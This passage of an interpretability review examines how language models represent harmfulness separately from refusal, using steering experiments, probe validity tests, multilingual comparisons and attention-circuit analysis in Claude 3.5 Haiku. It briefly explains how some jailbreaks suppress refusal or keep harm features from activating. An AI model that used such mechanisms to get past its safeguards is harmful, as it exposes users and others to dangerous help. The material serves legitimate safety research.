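where $h(x)$ is the activation for instruction $x$ at the chosen layer and token, and each $\mu$ is a group average. A positive value means that the instruction lies closer to the refused harmful group. The results for the two groups in which the model misbehaved were as follows.

| Group | Closer at the last instruction token to | Closer at the last template token to |
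|---|---|---|
| Harmful, answered | harmful, refused | harmless, answered |
| Harmless, refused | harmless, answered | harmful, refused |

The activations at the last instruction token grouped by whether the request was harmful, while those at the last template token grouped by whether the model was about to refuse. A harmless request that the model wrongly refused therefore had activations similar to those of other harmless requests at the end of the user's text, and similar to those of other refused requests a few tokens later.

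Zhao and colleagues also measured every template token and the three tokens before them, averaging over the middle layers. The last instruction token was the only one where both misbehaving groups fell on the side that matched their harmfulness in every model they tested. The claim therefore applies only to that token, and a researcher who looked for the harm signal a token or two away might get a less clear result.

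The model uses activations at the last template token to produce the first word of its reply, so it is not surprising that they predict refusal. Zhao and colleagues also raise an alternative explanation, that these activations might still represent harmfulness and the model might have misjudged some requests by that point. It would answer harmful requests that it had come to treat as harmless and refuse harmless ones that it had come to treat as harmful, which would produce the same clusters.

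Zhao and colleagues also used the measure to score individual requests at each position. On jailbreak prompts, the refusal scores were generally negative, while the harm scores stayed high for only some types of jailbreak. Some jailbreaks may therefore suppress refusal without making the request look harmless. The researchers used the harm score to build a filter called Latent Guard, and report that harmful fine-tuning changed the score very little.

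### Why steering alone cannot separate them

Zhao and colleagues computed a harm direction at the last instruction token and a refusal direction at the last template token. They then steered the hidden states of harmless instructions along each direction in Qwen2, Llama 2 and Llama 3.

Adding either direction made models refuse harmless requests. For example, a model that would normally explain how to make a cake declined when the refusal direction was added. The harm direction may have caused refusals by making requests seem dangerous to the model, but it would also have caused them if it were actually a second refusal direction.

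In Llama 2, the harm and refusal directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.1, so adding the harm direction with strength $\alpha$ raises the score along the refusal direction by about $0.1\alpha$ at that layer. For comparison, Reblitz-Richardson calculated that two unrelated directions in OLMo-3 have a typical similarity of 0.012, and that random directions matched to the uneven spread of the model's activations stay below 0.07 in 95% of cases. The overlap in Llama 2 is probably not zero, but it seems too small to explain the refusals by itself.

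However, a small overlap does not show that one of the directions represents harm. All eleven refusal directions in Gemma produced refusals, even though some were nearly at right angles to each other. Distinguishing a harm direction from a refusal direction requires a situation in which the two should lead to different outputs.

### The reply inversion test

Zhao and colleagues created such a situation with their reply inversion test. The prompt describes what a user wants and asks whether this could cause harm, and the model must answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" if it could not. A model that recognises harm should decline an ordinary harmful request, but in this test the same recognition should lead it to answer "Certainly".

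In one example, the user wants to make a cake. Without steering, the model answers "No", because making a cake is harmless. When the researchers add the harm direction, the answer changes to "Certainly", as if the request were harmful. When they add the refusal direction, the answer generally stays "No".

This result is hard to explain if the harm direction is just another refusal direction, because pushing the model towards words of refusal should have reinforced the "No". The harm direction also can't simply push the model towards agreement, because it makes the model decline direct requests. A change in how the model assesses the request would explain both effects.

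The cake example is weaker evidence about the refusal direction, since an intervention with no effect would also leave the answer at "No". In the harmful version of the test, the user wants to make a bomb, and the unsteered model answers "Certainly". Subtracting the harm direction changes this to "No", and so does adding the refusal direction. If the refusal direction represented harmfulness, adding it should have made the model more likely to say "Certainly", but the model instead gave the answer that means the request is harmless.

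| Intervention | Direct harmless request | Asked whether a harmless request could cause harm | Asked whether a harmful request could cause harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | answers | "No" | "Certainly" |
| Add the harm direction | refuses | "Certainly" | not shown |
| Subtract the harm direction | not shown | not shown | "No" |
| Add the refusal direction | refuses | mostly "No" | "No" |

The test is also partial evidence against the alternative explanation of the clusters, that activations at the last template token represent a late judgement of harm. If they did, steering along the direction found there should change the model's answers about harm in the same way as steering along the harm direction. Instead, it mostly leaves the answers unchanged for harmless requests and changes them in the opposite way for harmful ones.

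The LessWrong user jamies raised the objection that a "No" is not a refusal, in response to the chart of these results, which plots a "refusal rate". In Zhao and colleagues' other steering experiments, that term meant the share of replies with a phrase such as "Sorry". The user argued that if it now meant the share of "No" answers, the result might even undermine the claim that the refusal direction controls refusal, though it did not affect the main purpose of the test.

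Zhao, the paper's first author, confirmed that the rate was the share of "No" answers and explained that the prompt had asked for one of two words. The hypothesis was that models learn during fine-tuning to refuse with certain words, and that the refusal direction mostly carries the signal to produce those words. Which words appear depends on the context. When jamies asked what would happen if the prompt did not specify the two answers, Zhao said the model might sometimes ignore the question and decline, and sometimes answer with something like "No".

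The objection seems right about the refusal direction, which may represent negative replies more than the decision not to help. That would fit the harmful version of the test, in which refusal steering produces a plainly wrong "No". It would also make the direction an imperfect measure of refusal, particularly for models that decline without stock phrases. The objection is less of a problem for the case for a separate harm direction, which rests mainly on the change from "No" to "Certainly".

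### Repeating the test with matched controls

Steering strongly in any direction can disrupt a model's processing, and when only two answers are permitted, disruption alone might change one into the other. Researchers usually control for this by also steering with a random vector of the same length. If the random vector changes as many answers as the harm vector, the harm direction has no special role. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) describes several ways such measurements fail but still produce a plausible number.

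In September 2026, Reblitz-Richardson reported repeating the reply inversion experiment on two other models. Steering along the harm direction changed 33% of the answers in Qwen2.5-14B. In Llama-3.1-8B it changed 23% at first, but with matched steering strength and a random direction as a control, it changed none and pushed the replies towards "safe", the opposite of the expected effect. Reblitz-Richardson therefore bases the causal claim on the Qwen model alone.

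This weakens the evidence but does not overturn the original finding. The models Zhao and colleagues tested included Llama 3, which is closely related to Llama-3.1-8B but not the same model. The effect of steering also depends on its strength. An earlier attempt by Reblitz-Richardson found no effect, apparently because the vector had the wrong magnitude. Steering may have failed in Llama-3.1-8B for the same reason, or the harm direction in that model might not influence its answers at all. Even in Qwen, two-thirds of the answers stayed the same. The replication gives figures only for the harm direction, so the contrast with refusal steering still rests on the original experiments.

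Reblitz-Richardson also compared the two directions in GPT-OSS-20B, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. Along the harm direction, the averages for harmful and harmless requests were about five standard deviations apart. The harm direction's cosine similarity to a refusal direction from later in the prompt was 0.16, close to the value in Llama 2. At the last instruction token, the similarity between harm and refusal directions was 0.98, which Reblitz-Richardson attributes to building them from overlapping sets of prompts. Within the model's written reasoning, it was 0.49. The 0.98 and 0.49 figures come from activations rescaled to limit the influence of a few very large values. How separate the two directions appear therefore depends heavily on where and how a researcher extracts them, and a refusal direction taken from the wrong token may be nearly identical to the harm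 direction.

A single "harm direction" may be a simplification. Zhao and colleagues found that harm directions vary more between categories of risk than refusal directions do. *harmfulness directions in olmo 1* (2026), a technical report with experiments by Bryan Maruyama and Daniele Pace, found that the directions for different kinds of harm in an OLMo model share some structure but do not converge on a single direction. A direction averaged over many kinds of harm could therefore miss a kind that was rare in the prompts used to compute it. A harmful request could then get a low harm score, and the model could answer it, even though the model registered the harm in some other direction.

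Models that can no longer refuse provide evidence of separation that does not depend on steering. Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, looked for a harm signal in 12 models, including some whose refusal behaviour had been removed. A direction fitted on 100 labelled examples of each class distinguished harmful from harmless requests with an average score of 0.982, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. If harm and refusal were a single signal, removing refusal should have made harmful requests much harder to detect. However, the score shows only that the information is still there, and some of it may come from the wording of the requests.

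## Whether harm probes read meaning or wording

A direction can separate harmful from harmless prompts almost perfectly and still have little to do with harm. In Llorente-Saguer's data, every prompt from AdvBench, a collection of harmful instructions, ended with a full stop, while only 0.1% of the harmless prompts from Alpaca ended with any punctuation. A rule based only on the final punctuation mark scored above 0.99 at separating the two sets. Llorente-Saguer therefore removed the punctuation before measuring anything, and the direction fitted to the edited prompts scored 0.982.

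The score in question is the AUC, the probability that a random harmful prompt gets a higher harm score than a random harmless one:

$$\mathrm{AUC} = P\big(s(x_{\text{harmful}}) > s(x_{\text{harmless}})\big)$$

A high AUC requires only that harmful prompts score higher, whatever produces the difference.

Differences in phrasing, length and vocabulary are harder to remove than punctuation, yet researchers still draw strong conclusions from scores on public test sets. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) reports F1 scores of 83% to 99% on three benchmarks for probes on Llama 3.1 8B. F1 penalises both missed harms and false alarms. The paper concludes that the model's activations already contain safety information in linearly separable form. But those probes have 12.6 million parameters, while a linear probe on a single activation vector from this model needs only about 4,100.

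### Removing the harm and keeping the form

In September 2025, Wang, Wei and colleagues argued in *False Sense of Security* that such probes learn surface patterns. Their probes were support vector machines, classifiers that place a boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples on either side. Each probe used the last layer's activation at the last prompt token. They tested the probes on seven models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 families, with 4 to 72 billion parameters.

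The probes were more than 98% accurate when the test prompts came from the same collections as the training prompts. On harmful prompts from other collections, they caught between 0% and 30.5% of HarmBench and between 0.4% and 43.4% of AdvBench. The probes therefore classified most of these prompts as harmless. Because both sets contain only harmful prompts, the results don't show whether the probes still ranked these prompts as more harmful than harmless ones.

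Wang and colleagues then had GPT-4o remove the harmful content from harmful prompts while keeping their grammar and length, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". Probes trained on the original harmful prompts and ordinary harmless ones classified only 8% to 37% of these cleaned prompts as harmless. GPT-4o next reworded cleaned prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench to avoid the typical phrasing of harmful instructions. The probes classified 82.7% to 100% of the reworded prompts as harmless, although the content was meant to be the same.

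The probes also reacted to vocabulary, flagging 40% to 80% of the 250 harmless prompts with alarming words in the XSTest test set. A classifier that only counted words and short phrases reached 84% to 100% accuracy on the original collections, usually above 95%. Probes on the first layer, where the model has done very little processing, reached 94% to 98%. Wang and colleagues concluded that the probes had learned instruction patterns and trigger words instead of harmfulness.

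That conclusion is well supported for these probes, but it doesn't follow that the activations contain no harm signal. Suppose an activation holds two numbers, one for the form of the prompt ($a$ for the typical harmful form, $-a$ otherwise) and one for its harm ($b$ or $-b$). In the training data the two always go together, so harmful prompts sit at $(a, b)$ and harmless ones at $(-a, -b)$. A difference in means then points along $(a, b)$, as does the boundary-based probe. A cleaned prompt has the harmful form without the harm, and its score is

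$$(a, b)\cdot(a, -b) = a^2 - b^2.$$

With the cutoff at zero, the probe flags the cleaned prompt whenever $a$ is larger than $b$. A flag means that the model represents form more strongly than harm, but $b$ could still be well above zero. The training data did not push the probe toward either form or harm.

### Asking the model directly

Wang and colleagues also asked three of the models whether each prompt was malicious, allowing only "Yes" or "No" as answers. The models were 96.5% to 100% accurate on two harmful and two harmless collections of prompts. The researchers took this as evidence that the models understand harmfulness and that the probes fail to use that understanding.

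The contrast shows that a model may be able to classify a prompt even when a probe on its activations generalises badly, so a failed probe is poor evidence that the model is ignorant. The result is weaker evidence that the models judge prompts by meaning, because Wang and colleagues report no direct answers for the cleaned prompts. Word counts also work well on the collections they did use for the question. The case would be much stronger if the models had correctly called "How to make a bread" harmless.

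Answering the direct question is also a different task from responding to an ordinary request, just as Bugaud's analytical and operational prompts set different tasks. A correct answer to the direct question therefore does not show that a harm signal is present during an ordinary request.

### Probes that beat the words

A fairer test is to train the probe on data in which wording and harm don't always go together. XSTest provides such data by pairing its harmless prompts with 200 unsafe ones that use the same alarming words. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes on four base models this way and tested each on a type of prompt absent from its training data. For instance, a probe tested on figurative uses of "kill" had not trained on any.

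The probes reached AUCs of 0.878 to 0.931, while the best classifier given only the text reached 0.728. The activations therefore held information about harm that this kind of classifier could not extract from the words.

Much of the advantage disappeared on prompts from OR-Bench, a test set for over-refusal. There the probes scored 0.669 to 0.840 and the text classifier 0.640. At their default cutoff the probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful, compared with at most 3% of ordinary Alpaca instructions. Tsatsos's answer to whether the probes read more than words is "only partly". (The OR-Bench labels come from automated moderation, so some of the apparent errors may be mistakes in the labels.)

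The cutoff that caught 90% of the unsafe XSTest prompts also failed to carry over to OR-Bench, where it caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts. A similar shift could explain part of the collapse that Wang and colleagues saw on new collections, since they measured accuracy at a fixed boundary.

Llorente-Saguer found much better transfer when measuring how well the directions ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones. Directions fitted on AdvBench and Alpaca separated two unseen harmful collections from the harmless XSTest prompts with average AUCs of 0.975 and 0.979. This is evidence that the directions don't just detect trigger words, since the harmless prompts also contained alarming words. But the harmful and harmless prompts came from different sources and may have differed in style. Llorente-Saguer also found that two ways of reading activations from the same layer gave harm directions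 about 73° apart, although both separated the prompts well. A successful probe therefore finds one of several usable directions. These problems matter less for Zhao and colleagues' harm direction, because the evidence for it includes steering as well as separation.

### Harm directions in an untrained network

A network with random weights has learned nothing about harm, so any separation it supports between harmful and harmless prompts must come from the text itself. In an exploratory study of OLMo 3 7B, Maruyama and Pace computed directions for seven kinds of harm at 39 points from the start of training to the finished assistant. They took the harmful prompts from BeaverTails and the harmless ones from Alpaca.

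The directions already had AUCs of about 0.9 near random initialisation. Random weights still turn different words into different vectors, so a direction can separate the two collections by words that are common in one and rare in the other.

Maruyama and Pace then had a language model rewrite the test prompts in different vocabulary while preserving their meaning. Early scores fell to between 0.6 and 0.8 for some kinds of harm but stayed near the maximum for violence and privacy. Even the lower scores were above the 0.5 expected by chance, so the rewriting had evidently left other cues in place.

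The results were more sensible when the prompts that Wang and colleagues had cleaned served as the harmless examples. The untrained network scored near chance, and its score broadly rose during training. With the reworded versions, early scores were high again because the harmless prompts again differed from the harmful ones in phrasing.

The rise on cleaned prompts is compatible with Wang and colleagues' finding that probes flag most of them, because AUC depends only on how prompts rank. In the two-number example, an original harmful prompt scores $a^2 + b^2$ and its cleaned version scores $a^2 - b^2$, so the harmful one scores higher by $2b^2$ even if both lie above the cutoff. A probe can therefore have a high AUC on such pairs and still flag nearly every cleaned prompt. On this reading, the rise reflects a harm signal that grows during training, though the study covers only one model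 and Maruyama and Pace present it as a starting point for further work.

The seven directions shared a component but remained distinct, and some were closer together than others. Violence, non-violent crime, financial crime and drugs formed a fairly tight group. Discrimination and hate speech were further from that group, and privacy was the clearest outlier. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing* (2025) describes a similar shared component for 55 finer categories. Their probe directions occupied a space of few dimensions, with one dominant direction.

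Part of the shared component may be an effect of the method. Each direction in the OLMo study is the average for one kind of harm minus an average over Alpaca prompts, so all seven include whatever distinguishes BeaverTails from Alpaca. The grouping was also partly visible in the untrained network, which suggests shared vocabulary or sentence structure. Neither point explains why the directions remain distinct at the end of training, though differences in vocabulary between kinds of harm might.

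### Harm features in English and Hindi

Translation changes nearly every word of a prompt but roughly preserves its meaning, so it offers another way to test whether harm probes read meaning or wording. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* covers 23 languages. On average, the models refused 87.9% of harmful prompts in languages with plenty of online text and 43.9% in languages with little. A harm direction computed from the languages with plenty of text still separated harmful from harmless prompts in the others, usually with an AUC above 0.85. The paper concludes that the models often represent the harm but fail to act on it.

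Balani and Panda (2026), in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, dispute this reading because the harmless prompts were too easy to recognise. They trained probes on English prompts and tested them on translations into nine languages. One version of the test contrasted AdvBench with Alpaca, and the other used the harmful and harmless prompts of XSTest. These are some of the AUCs for Qwen2.5-7B:

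| Language | AdvBench and Alpaca | XSTest |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1.000 | 0.997 |
| French | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| Hindi | 1.000 | 0.931 |
| Swahili | 0.991 | 0.786 |
| Amharic | 0.977 | 0.561 |

A second model, Aya Expanse, showed a similar pattern on XSTest, with an AUC of 0.980 for Hindi and 0.547 for Amharic. Poor translation doesn't seem to explain all of the difference between languages. The Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese translations were of similar measured quality, but Qwen's AUC fell by 0.208 in Telugu and by less than 0.04 in the other two.

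The high scores also call for caution because the test prompts were translations of the prompts the probe was trained on. If the model gives a sentence and its translation similar activations, the probe could succeed by matching examples, without detecting harm in general. The Hindi result shows that something carries over from English, but prompts that were new in both languages would better test what carries over.

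*When Safety Speaks a Language* (Upadhyaya and Sikdar, August 2026) seems at first to suggest that harm features depend on the language of the prompt. The paper used sparse autoencoders to find features in three models across eight languages. At layer 25 of Llama 3.1 8B, none of the five features most associated with harm in English were among the top five for Hindi. The two sets also had nearly unrelated directions, since the cosine similarity between each English feature and its closest Hindi counterpart averaged 0.021. Other language pairs were much more similar, and the same measure was 0.684 for Arabic and Russian in the late layers of Qwen2.5 7B.

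Upadhyaya and Sikdar chose these features for predicting whether the model's response would be harmful, whereas a harm probe tests for harm in the prompt. Their prompts all came from a set of potentially harmful questions. A feature chosen this way may reflect a decision to comply, which need not involve recognising harm. English and Hindi could therefore share a harm signal and still differ in these features. Five features per language is also a small sample from a dictionary of about 33,000.

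Removing the Hindi features in Llama cut harmful responses from 27.2% to 8.2%, so these features affect behaviour. But the model also wrote noticeably less Hindi, and judges rated only 76.1% of its responses as fully fluent. The judges were told to count incoherent answers as safe, so some of the improvement may come from damage to the model's writing.

### Controls for a harm probe

A convincing probe needs to pass tests in which wording and harm come apart. The following pairs, mostly invented, illustrate them.

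| What the test controls | Example pair | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Alarming words | "How can I kill a Python process?" / "How can I kill a person?" | The second scores higher |
| Form of the request | "Write a letter that tricks my aunt into sending money" / "Write a letter that thanks my aunt for sending money" | The first scores higher |
| Choice of words | "How do I forge my doctor's signature?" / "I signed my own sick note. What would make it pass as my GP's?" | Both score high |
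| Formatting | "Suggest a recipe for bread." / "Suggest a recipe for bread" | Both score equally low |
| Text near the probed token | "I'm locked out of my flat. How do I open the door?" / "My neighbour is away and I want her jewellery. How do I open the door?" | The second scores higher |
| Source of the prompt | "Write a message that threatens a witness." / "he testifies friday, what do i text him so he's too scared to go" | Both score high |
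| Language | "How do I pick someone's pocket?" / "मैं किसी की जेब कैसे काटूँ?" (the same question in Hindi) | Both score high |

Where both prompts should score high, the test also needs similarly worded harmless prompts, because a probe that flags everything would otherwise pass.

The most direct control for wording is to use pairs of prompts that differ in only a few words. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) uses six large datasets of such pairs. However, a probe can still tell the prompts apart by the words that differ. If "How can I kill a person?" is paired with a harmless question that also contains "kill", the probe could treat "person" as a sign of harm. Adding "How can I thank a person?" to the harmless prompts fixes this, because neither "kill" nor "person" alone then determines the label.

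Excluding requests that contain dangerous words doesn't stop probes from relying on wording either. *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (2026) describes pairs of harmful and harmless requests about the same photograph. After every pair containing a term from a list of 80 hazard words was excluded, probes given a blank image instead of the photograph still scored about 0.97. The paper attributes this to differences in sentence structure and in what the requests refer to.

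The locked-door pair follows a design from *They Infer What You Meant* (2026), which is about whether someone sharing their work wants praise or criticism. Both messages end in identical text, and the probe reads a token there, so any difference in its output must come from the earlier clause. The test also uses phrasings of that clause that were not in the probe's training data. Otherwise, the probe could succeed by learning the clause's vocabulary, since attention carries information about those words forward to later tokens.

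Each of these tests should also compare the probe with a classifier that sees only the text and with the same kind of probe on an untrained copy of the model. If the probe on the untrained copy rates the letter that tricks an aunt as more harmful than the letter that thanks her, the pair is too easy to show whether a probe reads meaning or wording.

Testing on a new source can reveal cues that researchers didn't think to control for. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained probes on 18 datasets of harmful requests, jailbreaks, other attacks and harmless text, leaving out one dataset at a time for testing. For Llama 3.1 8B, the AUC was 0.996 when training and test prompts came from the same datasets and 0.912 when the test dataset was new. Across the models that Fomin analysed with sparse autoencoders, 28% to 44% of the probes' most important features depended on particular datasets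 being in the training data. An AUC of 0.912 is still far above chance, so the probes had learned something general about malicious prompts. That could be a style that many attack datasets share, so a new source also needs matched harmless prompts.

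## How the harm signal reaches the refusal decision

Zhao and colleagues found the harm signal most clearly at the last instruction token and the refusal signal at the last template token, a few tokens later. Only attention moves information between tokens, so any information about the user's request that affects the refusal signal must arrive through attention. Attention might carry a general signal that the request is harmful, or it might carry the topic and wording, which later layers turn into a refusal. Researchers have traced parts of this connection in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and in several open-weight models.

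### From a specific danger to a refusal

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examines why Claude 3.5 Haiku refuses to write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia. Haiku will advertise either product alone, but mixing the two creates a toxic gas. Neither word is alarming by itself, so a model that reacted only to alarming words would probably write the advertisement.

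"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" studies Claude 3.5 Haiku using a replacement model, in which about 30 million features stand in for the original's MLP layers. For a given prompt, the paper uses the replacement model to draw an attribution graph, which estimates how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the next word. Haiku usually begins a refusal with "I apologize", so the paper traces the graph backwards from the "I".

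In the graph, features for the individual words activate features for the danger of mixing cleaning chemicals, which activate a group of "harmful request" features. These activate features for refusing, which make "I" the likely first word of the response. Features that respond to a conversation between a human and an assistant also contribute to the refusal.

Because the graph describes the replacement model, Lindsey and colleagues checked it by suppressing groups of features in Haiku itself. These are the results in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*:

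| Suppressed features | Haiku's reply |
|---|---|
| Danger of mixing bleach and ammonia | Writes the advertisement, with a warning later on |
| Harmful request | Writes something closer to a public safety announcement |
| Conversation between human and assistant | Warns the user immediately |

The safety announcement suggests that the model represents a specific danger and the harmfulness of the request in separate steps. When the harmful-request features were suppressed, the danger features stayed active and shaped the reply but did not produce an immediate refusal. A probe trained on harmful and harmless prompts could detect either step, so a high harm score does not show whether the model has represented the request as harmful.

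Lindsey and colleagues also estimated how features connect across prompts. Features for assassination, criminals and blackmail all fed a general harmful-request feature. The specific features are active mostly in ordinary text, while the general ones respond when a user asks an assistant for something harmful. The researchers suspect that pretraining supplies the specific features and that later training connects them. In graphs for 200 harmful prompts, they found several dozen features that were consistently influential when Haiku refused. These features fell into several loose groups, so refusal in Haiku probably involves more than a threshold on a single harm score.

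A dangerous topic does not always activate the general harmful-request features. In a jailbreak that disguised a request for weapon instructions, Haiku named the weapon in its reply, and features for the weapon became active, but features for making it did not, and the harmful-request features stayed weak. When Lindsey and colleagues artificially activated a feature for making the weapon, the harmful-request features became active too, and Haiku could refuse immediately. Activating features for the weapon in general raised the probability of refusal to only 6%. Haiku had apparently failed to connect the weapon with the request for instructions.

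In a much smaller model, Gemma-2-2b-it, a topic can sometimes be enough to trigger refusal. *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal* describes experiments with three harmless prompts that the model was close to refusing. One was a question about how to run a laboratory experiment on a new bacterium. The model normally answered it, but refused when the researchers activated an "infectious disease" feature. A strong topic feature could cause over-refusal in the same way, but three handmade prompts are too few to show how often that happens.

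Lindsey and colleagues chose the refusal circuit in Haiku from the cases where their method worked. They estimate that their graphs give satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try. The graphs also treat attention patterns as fixed, so they show what information passed between tokens but not why a part of the model attended to one token rather than another.

### How features direct attention

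An attention layer contains several heads, each of which draws on earlier tokens in its own proportions. For the token that is receiving information, a head computes a vector known as a query. For each token that might supply information, it computes a key and a value. The match between query and key determines how much of the value the head copies. If $x_q$ is the residual stream at the receiving token and $x_k$ is the residual stream at the supplying token, the attention score is

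$$s = (W_Q x_q)^{\top}(W_K x_k) = x_q^{\top} W_Q^{\top} W_K\, x_k,$$

where $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are matrices that the head learned in training. The head converts its scores into weights that add up to one. Two tokens with scores $s_1$ and $s_2$ receive weights in the ratio $e^{s_1 - s_2}$, so only the difference between their scores affects how the head divides its attention between them.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, split these scores into contributions from pairs of features. The residual stream is roughly a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by how active the feature is. If the features at the receiving token have activations $a_i$ and directions $u_i$, and those at the supplying token have activations $b_j$ and directions $v_j$, then

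$$s \approx \sum_i \sum_j a_i\, b_j \,\big(u_i^{\top} W_Q^{\top} W_K\, v_j\big).$$

The full version adds a constant bias and an error term for whatever the features miss. A pair with a positive term increases attention to the supplying token, and a pair with a negative term reduces it. A pair has no effect when either feature is inactive, because the two activations are multiplied.

Kamath and colleagues applied this to multiple-choice questions, such as which year the Second World War ended. In Haiku, a "correct answer" feature is active over the option 1945, and another feature at the end of the prompt represents the need to answer a multiple-choice question. The two features together cause a small set of attention heads to attend to 1945 and carry its letter to the end of the prompt. These heads also tend to attend to correct answers without the second feature, but more weakly.

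### How harmful intent disrupts a correct answer

Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, used the same method to study how a user's stated harmful purpose affects the model's answers. They wrote 129 two-choice questions, all of which Haiku answered correctly. When a statement of harmful intent came before each question, Haiku's accuracy fell to 48.1%. The base model showed no such drop. Goel and colleagues present the work as preliminary.

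Guessing would give an accuracy of about 50%. If Haiku reliably chose the wrong answer, its accuracy would be close to zero, and a user could find the right answer by choosing the other option. The average result looks more like interference with the normal mechanism than a policy of answering wrongly.

Goel and colleagues measured the "correct answer" feature to check whether the harmful statement had changed which answer the model represents as correct. The feature was weaker than before, but in 93% of cases it was still more active over the right answer than over the wrong one. However, the heads often attended more to the wrong answer, so the errors are not explained by a later layer switching the letter after the heads had selected the right answer.

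Goel and colleagues traced the interference to a feature they call "refuse and redirect", which is normally active when the model detects harm in a request and offers an alternative. Here it acts on the query side and interacts negatively with harm-detection features on the key side. In one standard answer-selecting head, the interaction was 3.4 standard deviations below the average for 1,000 random pairs of features. The refusal feature had almost no interaction with the "correct answer" feature. It therefore pushes attention away from text where the harm-detection features are active, rather than suppressing correct answers directly.

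A simplified version with four features shows how this can change an answer. Let $n$ be the activation of the feature for needing an answer, and $r$ that of the refusal feature. For each option, let $c$ be the activation of the "correct answer" feature and $h$ that of harm detection. With positive constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$, an option's score is $s = \alpha n c - \beta r h$, and the difference between the two options is

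$$s_{\text{right}} - s_{\text{wrong}} = \alpha n\,(c_{\text{right}} - c_{\text{wrong}}) \;-\; \beta r\,(h_{\text{right}} - h_{\text{wrong}}).$$

Suppose the first term is 2 and the second, before subtraction, is 2.5. The difference is then −0.5, and the head gives the right answer only about 0.6 times as much attention as the wrong one. If $r$ falls to zero, the difference returns to 2 and the right answer gets about 7.4 times as much attention. (These numbers are invented.)

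If $r$ is zero, the harm signal has no effect on the score, however strong it is. If harm detection is equally strong on both options, its effects cancel out. In this simplified version, accuracy falls only if harm detection is stronger on the right answer. This is plausible, since the right answer is the one that could help the user carry out the harm.

Goel and colleagues changed each side of the interaction in turn.

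| Condition | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No statement of harmful intent | 100% |
| Harmful intent stated | 48.1% |
| Harmful intent stated, refusal feature suppressed | 93% |
| Harmful intent stated, harm feature suppressed on the right answer | no consistent recovery |
| Harmful intent stated, harm feature raised on the wrong answer | 81% |

Suppressing the refusal feature removed 93% of the errors, which is good evidence that they depend on it. Suppressing it only on the query side of some middle-layer heads worked equally well, which suggests that most of its effect passes through attention. The share of errors that remained, 7%, matches the share of cases in which the "correct answer" feature favoured the wrong option, but Goel and colleagues do not report whether the two groups contain the same questions.

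The results for the harm feature are harder to explain. In the equation, lowering $h_{\text{right}}$ and raising $h_{\text{wrong}}$ by the same amount have identical effects, yet only raising harm on the wrong answer reliably helped. Goel and colleagues suggest that harm detection may be more distributed than the refusal feature, with many layers contributing to it before it affects refusal. Suppressing harm on the right answer might then require suppressing several features at once. They also found that the parts of the activations their features do not capture interact with the refusal feature in ways they haven't worked out.

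Redundancy could produce this pattern. If ten harm features are active over the right answer, removing one leaves nine, but an experimenter can raise a single feature over the wrong answer until it outweighs all ten. The experiment would then show that a harm signal is enough to push attention away, but not that the errors depend on the particular harm feature Goel and colleagues suppressed. It also shows that a harm signal's effect depends on its location, since a stronger signal over the wrong answer made Haiku more likely to give the right answer to a user with harmful intent.

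Giving a wrong answer is different from declining to help, and a two-choice format leaves little room for an ordinary refusal. Goel and colleagues also found that the refusal feature interacts negatively with a feature for lists of medical symptoms. When given such a list, the model usually recommends a doctor instead of giving a diagnosis. They saw a similar pattern when a user asked for a fake invoice and the model offered a template for a legitimate one. These cases suggest that the model has a more general way of steering a reply away from part of a request, but they do not establish that an outright refusal begins the same way.

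### Which parts of a model produce the refusal

Haiku's weights are not public, so outside researchers have looked for similar connections in open-weight models. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (Weng, He and colleagues, 2026) compared what attention and MLP layers add to the residual stream in 18 base models and the 18 assistants built from them. The models come from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families and have 1 to 27 billion parameters.

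To measure harm, they trained probes on the vector that each attention or MLP layer adds. To measure refusal, they converted the residual stream at each depth into scores for possible next words, as if the model stopped computing there. If $z_w(h)$ is the score for word $w$ given the residual stream $h$, their measure of support for refusal is

$$\mathrm{RES}(h) = \log \sum_{w \in \mathcal{R}} e^{z_w(h)} \;-\; \log \sum_{w \in \mathcal{C}} e^{z_w(h)},$$

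where $\mathcal{R}$ is a set of words typical of refusals and $\mathcal{C}$ a set typical of compliance. They calculated how much each layer changed this number on harmful prompts and subtracted the average change on harmless ones. A layer that makes refusal more likely for every prompt therefore scores zero.

In all 36 models, probes detected harm better from attention than from MLP layers, on average across layers. Only attention made harmful and harmless prompts easier to separate in the residual stream as a whole, mainly in the early layers. In all 18 assistants, the MLP layers added more support for refusing harmful prompts than attention did, mostly in the last quarter of the network.

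Weng and colleagues then changed attention in earlier layers, which shifted the final support for refusal. When they repeated the change but reset later MLP layers to their values from a normal run, much of the shift disappeared. Resetting later attention layers had a substantially smaller effect. Early attention therefore influences refusal partly through later MLP layers.

The usual objection to the harm half of this result is that probes on early layers may detect vocabulary instead of harm. The refusal half depends on a list of words that may not match well with how some models refuse. To check whether the MLP layers simply affected all words strongly, Weng and colleagues compared the refusal words with 16 matched control sets of other words. In the assistants, the MLP layers added 4.2 times as much support to the refusal words as to a typical control set.

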